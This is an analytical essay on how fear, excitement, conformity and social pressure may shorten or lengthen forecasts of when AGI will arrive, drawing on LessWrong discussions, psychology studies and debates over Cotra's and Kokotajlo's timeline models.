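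Suppose a reader starts at even odds on whether Amodei sincerely believes what he says about AI, and judges the delay three times as likely if he does, which is generous given the share price. The reader should now be 75% sure that he is sincere. This changes the reader's AGI forecast much less, because Amodei can be sincere and still be wrong about the date. Say the reader would put 45% on AGI by some year if he is sincere, since he sees evidence that outsiders don't, and 35% if he isn't. The forecast then rises from 40% to 42.5%.

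Even that may be too much, because the delay has little to do with dates. Someone who expected AGI in 2035 would also want the next model to be well aligned and hard to steal. METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate is much more direct evidence about the date. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and someone who wants a better forecast should try to narrow that range before worrying about Amodei's motives.

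## Fear, excitement and urgency

An early date can also appeal to people emotionally, even if believing in it brings them no funding or audience. Someone who is already frightened may be relieved to have a reason for the fear, and someone who is bored may enjoy the thought of living through the most important decade in history.

### Valentine's account

On 21 November 2022, nine days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Valentine published an essay on LessWrong called "Here's the exit". "Here's the exit" describes much of the site's talk about AI risk as a game powered by the body's fight-or-flight response. In this account, a person has a painful feeling that they can't bear to face and that has little to do with AI. Thinking intensely about the end of the world distracts them from the feeling but doesn't remove its cause, so the feeling returns and they repeat the cycle. Valentine compares this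 to alcoholism. His remedy is to pause when thoughts about AI come up, notice what one's body is feeling, and then carry on. He was also describing himself. His worst years in rationalist circles were 2015 and 2016, and he says he had to break down before he could stop.

Valentine proposes as a rule that if your body is in emergency mode and your survival doesn't depend on what you do in the next few minutes, you are not perceiving reality accurately. He doesn't deny that AI is dangerous, and he allows that the arguments may be correct. One reader replied with the example of a prisoner who will die of thirst in a few days behind a door with a five-digit lock. Trying all 100,000 codes at one a second takes nearly 28 hours, so the prisoner should hurry. Another reader answered that a pounding heart wouldn't help anyone enter codes. People can have good reason to hurry without having good reason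 to panic, so their panic is weak evidence of how near the danger is.

His 2025 essay, *Consider chilling out in 2028*, is more tentative and says more about groups. Valentine imagines people who were hurt before they could speak and who can express the pain only by describing the world as horrifying. Their friends' agreement feels a bit like being heard, but nobody has comforted them, so they have to cry louder. He expects this to keep the alarm rising even as predicted dates pass. When pressed, he said he didn't care much about childhood trauma in particular, and that his point was that people seem drawn to doom whether or not it is true. His best guess was that the movement exaggerates the danger but hasn't invented it, and he put the chance that the alarm is all projection close to zero.

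Readers suggested other needs that believing in doom might meet. One wrote that if the world is ending, nobody has to deal with overdue bills or the dishes in the sink. Another knew two people whose fear about the environment kept growing, and thought that they simply had anxiety and that blaming the planet let them feel like caring people instead of people who should see a doctor.

For any of this to shorten timelines, four things must be true: many members are in a lasting state of alarm, the alarm changes how probable things seem to them, it makes AGI seem *sooner* and not just worse, and the group keeps the alarm going. Valentine argues mainly for the first and last. Psychologists have studied the other two, at least in part.

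### How alarmed members are

"Here's the exit" got 100 points and 178 comments. An essay Valentine posted six weeks later on another subject got 163 points but only 56 comments, so "Here's the exit" clearly gave people more to argue about. Some commenters recognised themselves in it. One wished they had read it in 2018, when they were "spiraling really badly". Another said it would have been tremendously good advice for them, both for their wellbeing and for whether they did good or harm.

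Others reported nothing of the kind. One said that their inner experience wasn't like this, "not even a little", and that they still thought AGI was likely to wipe out humanity. Another worried that being so calm meant they didn't really believe in the danger. They tried picturing the catastrophe to see whether they would feel anything, and felt a sort of meditative sadness. A third, replying to the 2025 essay, said they worked 50 to 70 hours a week on projects meant to help, and would work about as hard if AGI were five years closer or fifteen years further away.

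These replies show that both kinds of member exist, but not how many of each, because people chose whether to comment. One commenter on the 2025 essay tried to avoid this problem by comparing how much attention subjects get with how much they matter. The commenter argued that timelines are much more gripping than useful, while research into how AI models work internally is useful but not very gripping, so a community that spends too much time on timelines is probably driven by emotion. The commenter concluded that some people in AI safety fit Valentine's description and others don't, and guessed that most do.

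The test is clever, but people also talk about timelines because they need a date to plan a career and because anyone can join in. The dates could also be right even if people talk about them too much.

Another commenter suggested measuring the emotion directly, with a standard mood questionnaire called PANAS or heart-rate data from smartwatches, to see whether people feel worse after becoming convinced of the danger. Valentine loved the idea but said he was poorly placed to carry it out.

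Alarm also tends to wear off. In *lc s shortform*, a 2026 LessWrong discussion of warning signs, one participant admits to having barely reacted, at a gut level, to a recent AI incident because such incidents had become so easy to predict. Another member found that the likely end of humanity stopped feeling raw after about 18 months and became an ordinary fact about the world. If fear had been sustaining that belief, the belief should have weakened when the fear did. Similarly, some readers felt better after taking Valentine's advice, or something like it, but at least one of them still thinks that AI may kill everyone. Fear could have helped to form these beliefs, but it can't be what maintains them now.

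### What fear does to a probability

In well-known studies published in 2001, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner found that fearful people were more pessimistic than angry people about what would happen to them. They found the same difference in a study where they induced the emotions by having students write about things that frightened or angered them. They proposed that fear comes with a sense that events are uncertain and out of one's control, while anger comes with a sense of certainty and control.

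Lerner and other colleagues then tested the idea on a real danger. About two months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, they used news reports and a writing task to make some members of a representative sample of 973 Americans more afraid and others angrier. The frightened group gave higher probabilities of harm over the coming year than the angry group. This task was much closer to AI forecasting than most laboratory tasks are, because people gave probabilities for a public threat over a stated period. The sample as a whole was also far too pessimistic, with the average respondent seeing about a 20% chance of personally being hurt by terrorism within the year. Valentine could fairly cite this as an example of how a frightened group estimates risk.

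Fear generally has a smaller effect than that example suggests. Shir Wake, Jolie Wormwood and Ajay Satpute (2020) combined 136 results from 9,544 people and found an average correlation of 0.22 between fear and either avoiding risks or judging them to be greater. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, whose estimates of the chance of AGI within ten years had a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, a correlation of that size would mean that the more fearful half gave estimates about three points higher on average than the other half. Fear may not cause all of that difference, because many of the studies measured fear rather than inducing it, and people who think a danger is likely have good reason to be afraid of it. The results also varied a lot between studies, and the researchers couldn't identify why.

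How much people like a technology also affects how risky they think it is, which psychologists call the *affect heuristic*. In 2000, Melissa Finucane and colleagues gave people information about technologies such as nuclear power. Those who read that the benefits were high rated the risks lower, although they had learned nothing new about the risks. Emir Efendić and colleagues repeated the experiment in two larger studies in 2022 and mostly found the same pattern, except that reading about low benefits didn't make the risks seem greater.

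This doesn't fit the movement very well. Someone who judged AI by a single good or bad feeling would think it either safe and useful or dangerous and useless, but many members think it could be both the best and the worst thing ever to happen. One of Valentine's readers found it suspicious that the people most scared of AGI were also the most scared of not building it. Another replied that both fears may follow from expecting AGI to be very powerful. During the Second World War, the same people might have thought the atomic bomb both vital to build and terribly dangerous.

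Valentine's theory needs something more specific than either of these effects, because people would have to attribute distress from one source to another. In the classic 1974 study of such *misattributed arousal*, Donald Dutton and Arthur Aron had a woman interview men who had crossed either a swaying footbridge high above a canyon or a low, solid bridge nearby, and offer them her phone number. Of the men who took it, 9 out of 18 from the high bridge later called her, compared with 2 out of 16 from the low one. The men on the high bridge may have mistaken fear for attraction. But the men had chosen which bridge to cross, so the two groups may already have differed, and the samples were tiny.

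Later research on moods has been mixed. Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore reported in 1983 that people were more satisfied with their lives as a whole when a researcher phoned on a sunny day, unless the researcher first drew their attention to the weather. That would support Valentine's cure, which also relies on noticing where a feeling comes from. But in 2013, Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless examined answers from over a million Americans and found that the weather hardly affected how satisfied they were with their lives.

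Stress may have the opposite effect to fear. Katrin Starcke and Matthias Brand (2016) combined 32 sets of results, with 1,829 participants, from experiments that put some people under stress and then had everyone make decisions under uncertainty. Stressed people took slightly more risks (by about 0.17 standard deviations). An argument that arousal distorts members' judgement therefore has to specify the kind of arousal, because the direction of the distortion depends on it.

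One experiment suggests that alarm may even correct a bias. Neil Garrett, Tali Sharot and colleagues (2018) asked people to estimate their chances of suffering various misfortunes, showed them the real averages, and asked again. Calm people changed their estimates more after good news than after bad. People expecting to give a stressful speech responded more to bad news than calm people did, and the imbalance disappeared. Firefighters on duty showed a similar pattern. Both groups were small, and other psychologists argue that the original imbalance is partly a statistical artefact. But if the result is right, frightened people may take worrying evidence about AI seriously sooner than calm people do.

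In almost all of these experiments, participants feel an induced emotion for a few minutes and give a quick answer. Forecasters such as Kokotajlo and Lifland spend months on a model, publish it and let critics look for bugs, so a passing mood shouldn't have much effect. But they still have to choose the model's inputs, and a mood that lasts for years could influence which ones they check. An hour-long experiment can't measure that. The laboratory results probably apply better to a newcomer who gives a quick estimate at a party than to these forecasters.

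### Worse or sooner

Nearly all of this research is about whether something bad will happen, not when. Suppose someone thinks AGI has a 20% chance of arriving within ten years and a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. They would then put the risk of a catastrophe from AGI arriving in that time at 5%. Fear could double that estimate to 10% by raising their estimate of the chance of AGI to 40%, which would be a large change in timelines, or by raising their estimate of the chance that it causes a catastrophe to 50%, which would leave their timeline unchanged.

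The second possibility seems at least as natural, because people are frightened of the catastrophe. One commenter on the 2025 essay claimed to be grimmer and more traumatised than most people on LessWrong, and to have *much longer* timelines. Valentine accepted this as only slight evidence against the trauma model, because most traumatised people don't become preoccupied with AI.

The closest thing to evidence that fear affects the dates people forecast comes from research on how far away events feel. Leaf Van Boven and colleagues (2010) found that events seemed closer in time when people described them emotionally. This could well be part of what happens when someone reads a vivid scenario about 2027. But feeling that an event is close is different from forecasting its date. Someone who dreads a dental appointment can feel that it is very near while knowing it is three weeks away.

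### What company adds

Research on children gives some support to Valentine's idea that people can keep each other upset by agreeing. Psychologists use the term *co-rumination* for friends repeatedly discussing their problems together. Amanda Rose and colleagues (2007) followed 813 American schoolchildren for six months. Girls who co-ruminated more became closer to their friends, but also more anxious and depressed. Boys who co-ruminated more became closer to their friends without the extra distress. The closeness would explain why people keep doing it even when it makes them feel worse. However, adults discussing AI are very different from schoolchildren discussing their problems, and Rose and colleagues didn't measure whether the children's beliefs became less accurate.

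The grim commenter with long timelines preferred a simpler explanation, that people want company. In this commenter's view, modern life offers few shared hopes, and people who worry together about short timelines at least have each other, while anyone who works on something else does so mostly alone. The commenter added that when you point this out, people tend to agree and then go back to talking as if their beliefs came only from the evidence.

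This would explain why people stay in the conversation and don't want to be the one who doubts the danger. It doesn't explain why they would expect the danger in 2028 rather than 2040. People could bond just as well over a danger fifteen years away, and climate activists have done so over dangers expected much later than that.

### A diagnosis that is hard to escape

Many of Valentine's critics accepted that his description fitted some people but objected that he applied it to everyone. He writes in the 2022 essay that you *have* to be living in an illusion to be in terror of the end of the world. When an imagined reader asks what to do about the real problem, he replies that the need for an answer comes from the addiction. One critic pointed out that you could say the same to Boston Red Sox fans, telling them that they suffer over their team, that their bodies are telling them to stop, and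 that any reason they give for carrying on proves they are hooked.

A member's denial of being driven by fear can't easily count in favour of the diagnosis. Suppose fear drives half of the members, and 80% of them would deny it if asked, as would 95% of the other members. The likelihood ratio of a denial is then 0.80 / 0.95, or about 0.84, so a denial should lower the probability that a member is driven by fear from 50% to 46%. An admission has a likelihood ratio of 0.20 / 0.05 = 4 and raises the probability to 80%. A denial would support the diagnosis only if frightened people denied being driven by fear more often than calm people did. In that case, admissions would count against the diagnosis, including those from the readers who thanked Valentine for describing them so well.

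By 2025 he had accepted much of this criticism. He asked what people would expect to see if he was right and what if he was wrong, and several of his earlier critics noticed the change. Others still called the trauma theory Bulverism, C. S. Lewis's word for assuming that people are wrong and then explaining why they made the mistake. One wrote that whether it is dangerous to build a superintelligence nobody can control does not depend on whether leading AI researchers "were held as a baby".

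Valentine replied that more arguments for doom wouldn't help, however good they were, because a frightened community would also find such arguments and agree with them. He compared the situation to having a panic attack in a burning building, where proving that there is a fire doesn't show that you are calm enough to find the door. Another commenter accepted this but pointed out that the danger could be near or far whether or not people are terrified. Discovering that members are terrified would make some of their arguments less informative, but it wouldn't show that the danger is far away.

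### The pull of a decisive moment

Excitement could also shorten timelines, and people are less likely to suspect it because it feels good. Valentine remembers his years of alarm as often thrilling. He was then involved with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which ran workshops on clear thinking. Even how to deal with the rubbish at a workshop seemed to affect whether humanity would survive. He says conversation at rationalist parties in the 2010s often turned to horrors such as infinite torture, most of which had no practical importance. One reader admitted that the doom game was fun and made them more motivated and confident.

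Fear and excitement should have opposite effects on how dangerous AI seems. Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky found in 1983 that reading a sad newspaper story raised people's estimates of how common many causes of death were, even causes unrelated to the story, while reading a happy one lowered their estimates. But both emotions could make AGI seem closer. People who long to take part in something momentous need it to happen while they are around.

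People who want to live in important times don't need them to come by 2030, however. A 25-year-old would still be in mid-career in 2045, so this wish fits almost any forecast the movement discusses. Some members also have the opposite taste. One would much rather build new things and explore new frontiers than prevent a disaster, and was "quite disappointed at reality for not conforming to my literary preferences".

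The evidence that enthusiasm leads to early dates is better for people who are building AI themselves. In a 1994 study, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average but took 56, and only about 30% finished by the date they had predicted. When people predicted how long someone else would take, they tended to guess too long. The tendency to underestimate how long one's own work will take, called the *planning fallacy*, is among the more dependable findings about human forecasts, and it is a reason to add time to an engineer's estimate for the next model. It applies less clearly to forecasters outside the companies, and people have mostly made the opposite error about recent AI progress, which has been faster than they predicted.

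Excitement also comes in bursts, because companies release models one at a time with a good deal of fanfare. Suppose someone gives AGI by some date a 30% chance, and thinks there is an 80% chance of an impressive release in the next three months, which would move them up to 32%. For 30% to be the right number now, the possible outcomes have to average out to it:

0.8 × 32% + 0.2 × *x* = 30%

This gives *x* = 22%, so three quiet months should move them down by eight points. Someone who goes up by two points after each launch but doesn't come down in the quiet periods will reach 50% after ten launches, even if AI is progressing exactly as they expected.

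Some forecasters avoid this. Kokotajlo, for example, moved his dates later during a year full of new models. One commenter on the 2025 essay described naturally drifting toward calm until OpenAI did something attention-grabbing or another "bogus" paper claimed that language models can innovate. The commenter then had to check whether the optimism had been a mistake. They found this stressful, but still put most of the probability on some unpredictable point in the 2030s. Checking after a surprise is sensible, but checking only after surprises that point toward early dates could skew a forecast.

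### What the belief does to people

Valentine treats distress as something people bring to the subject of AI, while Anna Salamon, a co-founder of CFAR, describes distress that begins after people engage with it. In *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles* (2020), she recalls talking over twelve years to a few hundred people who were starting to take seriously the idea that AI might soon transform the world. She thought the process was often more disruptive than losing a childhood religion.

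Her examples are small and rather sad. Someone who used to buy a hot cocoa now and then, because they had nothing important to do with the money, no longer knows whether that is allowed. They wonder whether they must agonise over each one, and whether buying it means they don't care. Another person goes to the beach as a task on a to-do list, because a good effective altruist plans not to burn out.

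Salamon attributes some of this to what she calls *reality-masking* puzzles, which are problems where the work trains you to stop noticing things. A tutor who wants to feel successful may start answering their own questions before the pupil can, and then see fewer signs of confusion. Similarly, a person who thinks they ought to be more alarmed could learn to push away whatever calms them down. But she also thinks that a future so unlike what people expect would be disorienting by itself, and that many people get over the worst of it.

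If Salamon is right, finding that members are distressed would do little to explain their timelines, because the belief would have come first. Researchers could test the two accounts by asking people how they felt *before* they heard about AI risk. Valentine's theory, unlike Salamon's, predicts that future believers were already unusually troubled. Both could be partly true, with distress and belief reinforcing each other. A person whose ordinary plans have stopped making sense may spend more time reading about AI, sleep less and have fewer friends who talk about anything else. Whatever the cause, being in that state makes it harder to judge probabilities well.

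### Wishing the danger away

Most people don't want to die or lose their jobs, so they also have a strong motive to believe that AGI is far off. One LessWrong member, troubled by nightmares about AI, described building up coping mechanisms over several years, most of them reasons why language models would never scale to superintelligence. These coping mechanisms had recently stopped working. The reasons might have been good, but by their own account this person used them for comfort.

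Cade Massey, Joseph Simmons and David Armor (2011) followed American football fans through a season as they predicted the results of games. The fans were too optimistic about their favourite teams, and remained so after weeks of results. The wider evidence on wishful thinking is more mixed. A 2007 review by Zlatan Krizan and Paul Windschitl found that wanting something to happen often had little effect on how probable people said it was, although it did affect their guesses about pure chance. If wishes distort AI forecasts, the effect may be small.

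It is also hard to say what a given person wants. A researcher who has spent ten years warning about AI would be glad to survive but might be embarrassed to learn that there had been nothing to worry about. A sick person may hope that AGI comes soon enough to cure them.

Being calm isn't proof of good judgment either. A commenter on the 2025 essay recalled that, early in the Covid pandemic, she told a woman in a hippie community when she had last been tested and what she had done since. The woman replied that the commenter looked well, and would be healthier if she didn't think about Covid too much.

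## Social pressures toward longer timelines

Social pressure, like wishful thinking, can make AGI seem further away than it is. For much of AI's history, a researcher risked looking like a crank by predicting human-level AI within ten years, but risked very little by predicting it in fifty. If that pressure was strong, many people, including members of the movement, may have overestimated how long human-level AI would take.

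### The respectable answer in 2019

Several people who commented on Taylor's essay about the "AI timelines scam" thought social pressure instead favoured longer timelines. One wrote that long timelines were the dominant view among AI researchers, who associated short ones with hype. Many researchers worried that the field would lose its credibility and funding if the hype collapsed. Those who had lived through the "AI winters", when funders gave up on AI after earlier promises failed, worried most. They saw long timelines as suitably sceptical and more scientifically respectable.

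The commenter linked to statements by Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and the roboticist Rodney Brooks that AGI was far away. The first three had just won the Turing Award for their work on deep learning, so they had as much to gain from excitement about it as anyone.

The statements show that respected people gave late dates, but they may have done so because of how they read the evidence, not because late dates were respectable. In 2023, Hinton said he used to think that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. By then there was a lot of new evidence, and expecting AGI soon had also become much less embarrassing, so either could explain his change of mind.

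Another commenter pointed out that it is comfortable to say AGI is unrealistic or very far off but narrower AI will change everything. Researchers who say this can see their work as important without having to think about what happens if the field reaches its ultimate goal. A field can therefore oversell its products to funders and still give late dates for AGI.

### Being wrong in company

Disagreeing with colleagues can be costly even for a forecaster who turns out to be right. The earlier model of an honest forecaster can include this cost. Suppose someone believes an event has probability *p* and states *q*, while the usual answer among people they respect is *m*. They pay one penalty for inaccuracy and another, with weight *k*, for standing out. Leaving out the part they can't affect, they want to minimise:

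(q − p)² + k(q − m)²

The best report is then:

q = (p + km) / (1 + k)

If *k* is 1, a person who believes the probability is 40% in a field where people usually say 10% will say 25%. They haven't learned anything from their colleagues, so this isn't deference, but a listener can't tell the difference.

Suppose everyone in the field privately believes 40% but wrongly thinks the others believe 10%, which psychologists call *pluralistic ignorance*. Each person states the midpoint, 25%. Once 25% is the usual answer, they say 32.5% the next time, then about 36%, and so on toward 40%. In this model, conformity delays the change in stated forecasts but doesn't prevent it, and the forecasts keep moving in the same direction with no news to justify it.

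The pull is toward whatever the usual answer happens to be. Among friends who all say 70%, the same person would say 55%.

### Assuming that little will change

Some late forecasts may come from a habit, only partly social, of predicting that nothing will transform the world this year. If such a change comes once in fifty years, a person who always predicts this is right 49 times out of 50 and wrong only in the year when the prediction matters. People reasonably trust forecasters with good records.

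Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, gives two examples of inventors who misjudged their own work. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that nobody could start a chain reaction in uranium, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Neither man seems to have worried about looking foolish, so these examples are better evidence that breakthroughs surprise people than that social pressure lengthens timelines.

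One reader of the essay explained why even being surprised by a breakthrough may not reflect a mistake. If you roll a 20-sided die until you get a 1, you should expect to need 20 more rolls on average, even just before the roll that produces it. Similarly, an expert who expects a long wait the year before a breakthrough may have been reasoning correctly. To show that a group's forecasts are biased, you need many forecasts, and breakthroughs must come early more often than those forecasts allowed for.

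### The smoke-filled room

Yudkowsky's main argument relies on an experiment in Latane and Darley's *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). Students completed questionnaires while the room slowly filled with smoke. Some were alone, some were with two other participants, and some were with two actors told to ignore the smoke.

| Who was in the room | How often anyone reported the smoke |
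|---|---|
| One student alone | 75% |
| Three students | 38% (three groups out of eight) |
| One student and two passive actors | 10% |

If three students each had a 75% chance of reporting the smoke, regardless of what the others did, at least one would have reported it in 1 − 0.25³ = 98% of the groups. Someone actually reported it in 38%, which is what you would expect if each student had only about a 15% chance. Students in groups also took longer to notice the smoke, over 20 seconds compared with about 5 for students who were alone.

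Yudkowsky attributes the result to pluralistic ignorance. Nobody wants to panic over something harmless, so people try to look calm while they check how the others are reacting. Each of them then sees only calm faces. A fire alarm ends this because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He thinks an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but people can respond to it without embarrassment.

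Yudkowsky then argues that AGI will have no such alarm. In his view, people who say it's too early to work on AI safety are implicitly waiting for one to make it acceptable to start. He borrows an example from the AI researcher Stuart Russell. If astronomers saw an alien spaceship that would land in thirty years, people would start preparing now. Yudkowsky says someone who truly thought it was too early would have a schedule of what to do and when, and he suspects that people without one are just procrastinating.

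The experiment is good evidence that the presence of calm people can stop someone from acting on a warning sign, although eight groups is a small sample. It is weaker evidence about timelines, because it measured people's actions rather than their probability estimates. *Bystander Apathy*, another essay by Yudkowsky, lists two standard explanations for such results: pluralistic ignorance and *diffusion of responsibility*, where each person leaves the job to someone else. Because of the second, a student who was sure there was a fire could stay seated, just as a researcher could expect AGI in ten years and leave the safety work to others. However, students who had stayed in the room told Latane and Darley they had decided the smoke was steam or something from the air conditioning, so their beliefs had probably changed too.

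One reader of the essay also objected that people obey fire alarms partly because schools drill them from childhood, which has nothing to do with avoiding embarrassment. Another objected that fires are common and easy to observe, whereas nobody has seen AGI arrive. We know the smoke in the experiment was real because the experimenters made it. If there had been no smoke, two calm neighbours would have usefully corrected anyone who thought they smelled it.

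The biggest weakness is that the experiment applies only to people in calm company. It fit a machine learning researcher in 2017 whose colleagues were all unconcerned about AGI. A new member of the movement in 2026 is among people several of whom are already alarmed, and someone who looks to others when the evidence is unclear will tend to become alarmed too.

Even the essay's effect on readers is hard to classify. One reader said it had raised their probability of short timelines "from very low to plausible", though the essay contains little direct evidence about when AGI will arrive. Perhaps it freed the reader from a fear of looking foolish, or perhaps a famous member of the movement made early dates seem more acceptable. The reader may also have reasonably concluded that, if experts often fail to see breakthroughs coming, forecasts should cover a wider range of dates and so give early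 ones more weight.

### Kokotajlo's claim about cascades

Kokotajlo has argued that information cascades are one of the main reasons people's timelines are as *long* as they are, at least in the movement. He made the claim a few years ago, when someone objected to his calling timelines of over twenty years "long". The objector thought the word made a radical position sound like the consensus, and worried about a cascade toward early dates.

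Kokotajlo offered three pieces of evidence and called the first two weak. He had once polled readers of a post about what AI developers could do with a trillion times more computing power, asking for both their "inside views" (roughly, their independent impressions) and their "all things considered views". The inside views gave notably shorter timelines, so taking other people's opinions into account had lengthened these readers' timelines. He also said that people who expected AGI within fifteen years often kept quiet, or were evasive about their reasons, for fear of helping someone build it. Finally, he said the public considered short timelines crazier than long ones.

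Deference could lengthen timelines in this way even if nobody made an obvious mistake. Suppose members would each estimate 2035 from direct evidence alone, while outside experts say 2060. The members give the outsiders 40% of the weight and say 2045. Newcomers assume the members' 2045 is based only on direct evidence, give the outsiders 40% of the weight again, and say 2051. People who learn from the newcomers in the same way say about 2055. The outsiders' opinion counts for more each time, although nobody has learned anything new about AI.

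Kokotajlo's poll supports the first step of this story but not the later ones. His readers were probably more open to early AGI than most people, and as the example of the 1,000 people showed, a group selected for high estimates *should* move toward outsiders' views. The poll shows which way deference moved them, but not whether it moved them too far. It also describes a time when outsiders usually expected AGI much later than the movement did. A newcomer who defers mainly to Kokotajlo and his colleagues today would move toward shorter timelines.

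The exchange itself contained some pressure toward shorter timelines. Kokotajlo said that the reasonable people he respected had medians between two and forty years away, and that people who said fifty or more were "pretty silly". A newcomer reading that would learn to avoid saying fifty or more. Kokotajlo and the objector eventually agreed to use numbers instead of "long" and "short".

### What members believed in private

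If members were hiding early dates, their private forecasts should have been earlier than their public ones. In a reply to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, the philosopher Toby Ord said that in 2017 he had asked well-known staff at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, to draw curves showing how likely they thought AGI was by each date. They didn't see one another's curves. The eight medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079.

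The middle of these is 2034, while Cotra's report for Open Philanthropy gave about 2050 three years later. William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, recalled in the same discussion that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than the report did. A participant in the LessWrong discussion of the post remembered a private talk in 2018 by about two people Open Philanthropy treated as senior advisers. They took short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality, because they feared others would hear that AI was important but not that it was dangerous. They kept quiet out of caution rather than embarrassment, but the effect would have been the same, because outsiders saw only the later dates.

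The sixteen-year gap is an imperfect measure of this effect, because the two forecasts came from different people and concerned different events. Cotra forecast "transformative" AI, which she defined as software with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. As Matthew Barnett pointed out to readers of the post, her report took this to mean the world economy growing by 20–30% a year, about ten times its current rate. In December 2025, Barnett's median for that event was still around 2045.

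### The social reading of Cotra's report

Some critics go further and suggest that social pressure affected the report's answer. The report estimates the computing power needed to train transformative AI, then how soon companies will be able to afford it as chips get cheaper, spending rises and algorithms improve. Small changes to these rates can move the date a long way. Suppose transformative AI needs about a million times more effective computing power than a company could afford in 2020, which is 20 doublings. It would arrive in 2050 if affordable computing power doubles every eighteen months, but in 2030 if it doubles every six months.

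In hindsight, the report underestimated how quickly algorithms would improve. One critic accepted that this might be the whole explanation, but suggested that social pressure may instead have more or less decided the answer in advance. In that case, if the figure for algorithms had been correct, Cotra would have adjusted something else until the date sounded reasonable again. The critic was accusing her only of the motivated thinking that most people do most of the time, not of deceiving anyone. Yudkowsky makes a similar charge against Open Philanthropy as a whole. He grants that its staff were earnest, but says they didn't realise how hard it is to keep what pleases funders and friends from influencing their beliefs about timelines.

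Scott Alexander found the social explanation less convincing after he looked into the report's errors. Only one study of algorithmic progress existed when Cotra was writing, so she had little room to choose another figure. She rounded it down, but rounding it up would still have given a date much too late. The critic replied that when Cotra shortened her timeline in 2022, she made about five changes, none of which was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. So a reasonable version of the model could have given an earlier date from the start.

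The critic also found the direction of the revision suspicious. Cotra had said it came mostly from thinking and talking to people, not from events in the world. A good reasoner can't predict which way further thought will move them, yet Cotra moved the same way as the general mood. Joe Carlsmith, a colleague, also moved that way, raising his estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe from about 5%.

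The two revisions are weaker evidence of social pressure than they look. If, without social pressure, each was equally likely to go either way, both would match the mood one time in four, so the match would favour the social explanation by at most 4 to 1. The ratio is lower if the original estimates were honest mistakes, because further thought should tend to correct them. If further thought had an 80% chance of moving each person in the direction they went, both would do so 64% of the time, and the likelihood ratio would be at most 1 / 0.64, or about 1.6. Both revisions also came before the release of ChatGPT, after which the mood changed much more.

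Open Philanthropy's later behaviour is just as ambiguous. According to Yudkowsky, when it ran a contest for essays that challenged its views on AI, all the money went to critics arguing for longer timelines or lower risk. The judges may have preferred respectable disagreement, or the best essays may have been on that side. Another of its reports, which pointed toward shorter timelines, appeared two months after ChatGPT. Someone who had worked on it said that the basic model existed by December 2021 and that its author spent the next year adding features and responding to feedback, though a cynic might suspect that staff held the report back until it was safe to publish.

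Yudkowsky also thinks effective altruists word their warnings mildly because of what people can say "in polite company". In *lukeprog's quick takes*, lukeprog, an Open Philanthropy employee, replied that their own inside view had been much blunter since 2010. The reply is about how dangerous AI is, not when it will arrive, but it shows that an institution's mild wording can be a poor guide to what its staff believe.

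The charge that social pressure lengthens timelines is no easier to test than the charge that it shortens them. Kokotajlo put his own parameters into Cotra's spreadsheet and got a median of about 2030, compared with Cotra's 2050. Yudkowsky thought this discredited the method, since anyone who can get either date from a model is presumably choosing parameters to fit an intuition. Kokotajlo replied that he thought the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people often fit models to what they already believe. A critic could claim that Cotra chose 2050 to look sensible, or that Kokotajlo chose 2030 to suit his friends, and nothing in the spreadsheet would disprove either claim. To test them, you would need to know what each forecaster expected before the first run, and which parameters they changed after seeing a date they didn't like.

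### Which pressure is stronger

In another online discussion, someone defending short timelines suspected that the pressures toward late dates are stronger overall. They cited pressures including a general distrust of weird ideas, the fear of sounding like a crackpot and the wish to sound like a sober sceptic. But a long list of pressures on one side is weak evidence that that side is stronger, because one strong pressure can outweigh five weak ones.

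The net effect of social pressures also differs from person to person. Suppose the evidence supports a 30% chance of early AGI for both a university researcher in 2019 and a new member of the movement in 2026. Fear of ridicule halves the researcher's odds, lowering that estimate to 18%. Excited friends double the new member's odds, raising that estimate to 46%. A survey that averaged the two would get 32% and show almost no bias, although both estimates are far from 30%.

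The date of a forecast matters because the forecasts that attract ridicule have changed. In 2019, a researcher who said "AGI in ten years" had to explain themselves to colleagues. In late 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies say such things in public, and within the movement it may take more nerve to say 2060. The earlier pressure can still affect an older forecast if the forecaster published a late date and has been reluctant to abandon it.

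Estimating the net effect therefore requires knowing how large each pressure is, whom it affects and when it acted. Ord's exercise comes closest to providing this, because it recorded each person's view before they heard the others' answers. Researchers could repeat it every year with the same people, including academics and officials as well as members, and compare the private curves with the dates those people gave in public. The gap would show how far each group was shifting its public forecasts, and in which direction. The comparison would not detect any pressure that had already changed people's private beliefs.

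## What a suspect origin shows about a belief

Suppose a critic proved that friends, funders and fear had all pushed members of the movement toward early dates. AGI could still arrive early. Critics who go straight from social causes to a verdict on the belief are making a *debunking argument*, a form that people also use against religious, moral and political beliefs. Applied to timelines, it runs:

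1. Members believe in short timelines because of a social process, S.
2. S would have produced that belief whether or not it was true.
3. So the belief is unsupported.

The word "because" in the first premise is ambiguous. In *You just believe that because*, Roger White (2010) gives the example of believing that a friend's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory causes the belief and is also a good reason for it. Similarly, someone may expect AGI soon because they read METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, which a flatmate sent them. They wouldn't hold the belief without the flatmate, but they base it on the estimate rather than on the flatmate's authority. To support the first premise, a critic has to show that social causes took the place of reasons. The evidence so far suggests that they partly did, for some members.

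The second premise is a matter of degree. Loyalty to a group might produce a belief regardless of the facts, but deference usually doesn't. In 2025 Kokotajlo moved his forecast later, and in 2026 he moved it earlier, partly in response to what AI systems could do, so anyone who copied him was indirectly responding to the evidence. Excitement also rises when companies release better models, which are evidence about when AGI will arrive. A critic therefore has to estimate how likely people would be to hold the belief if AGI were near, and how likely if it were far off.

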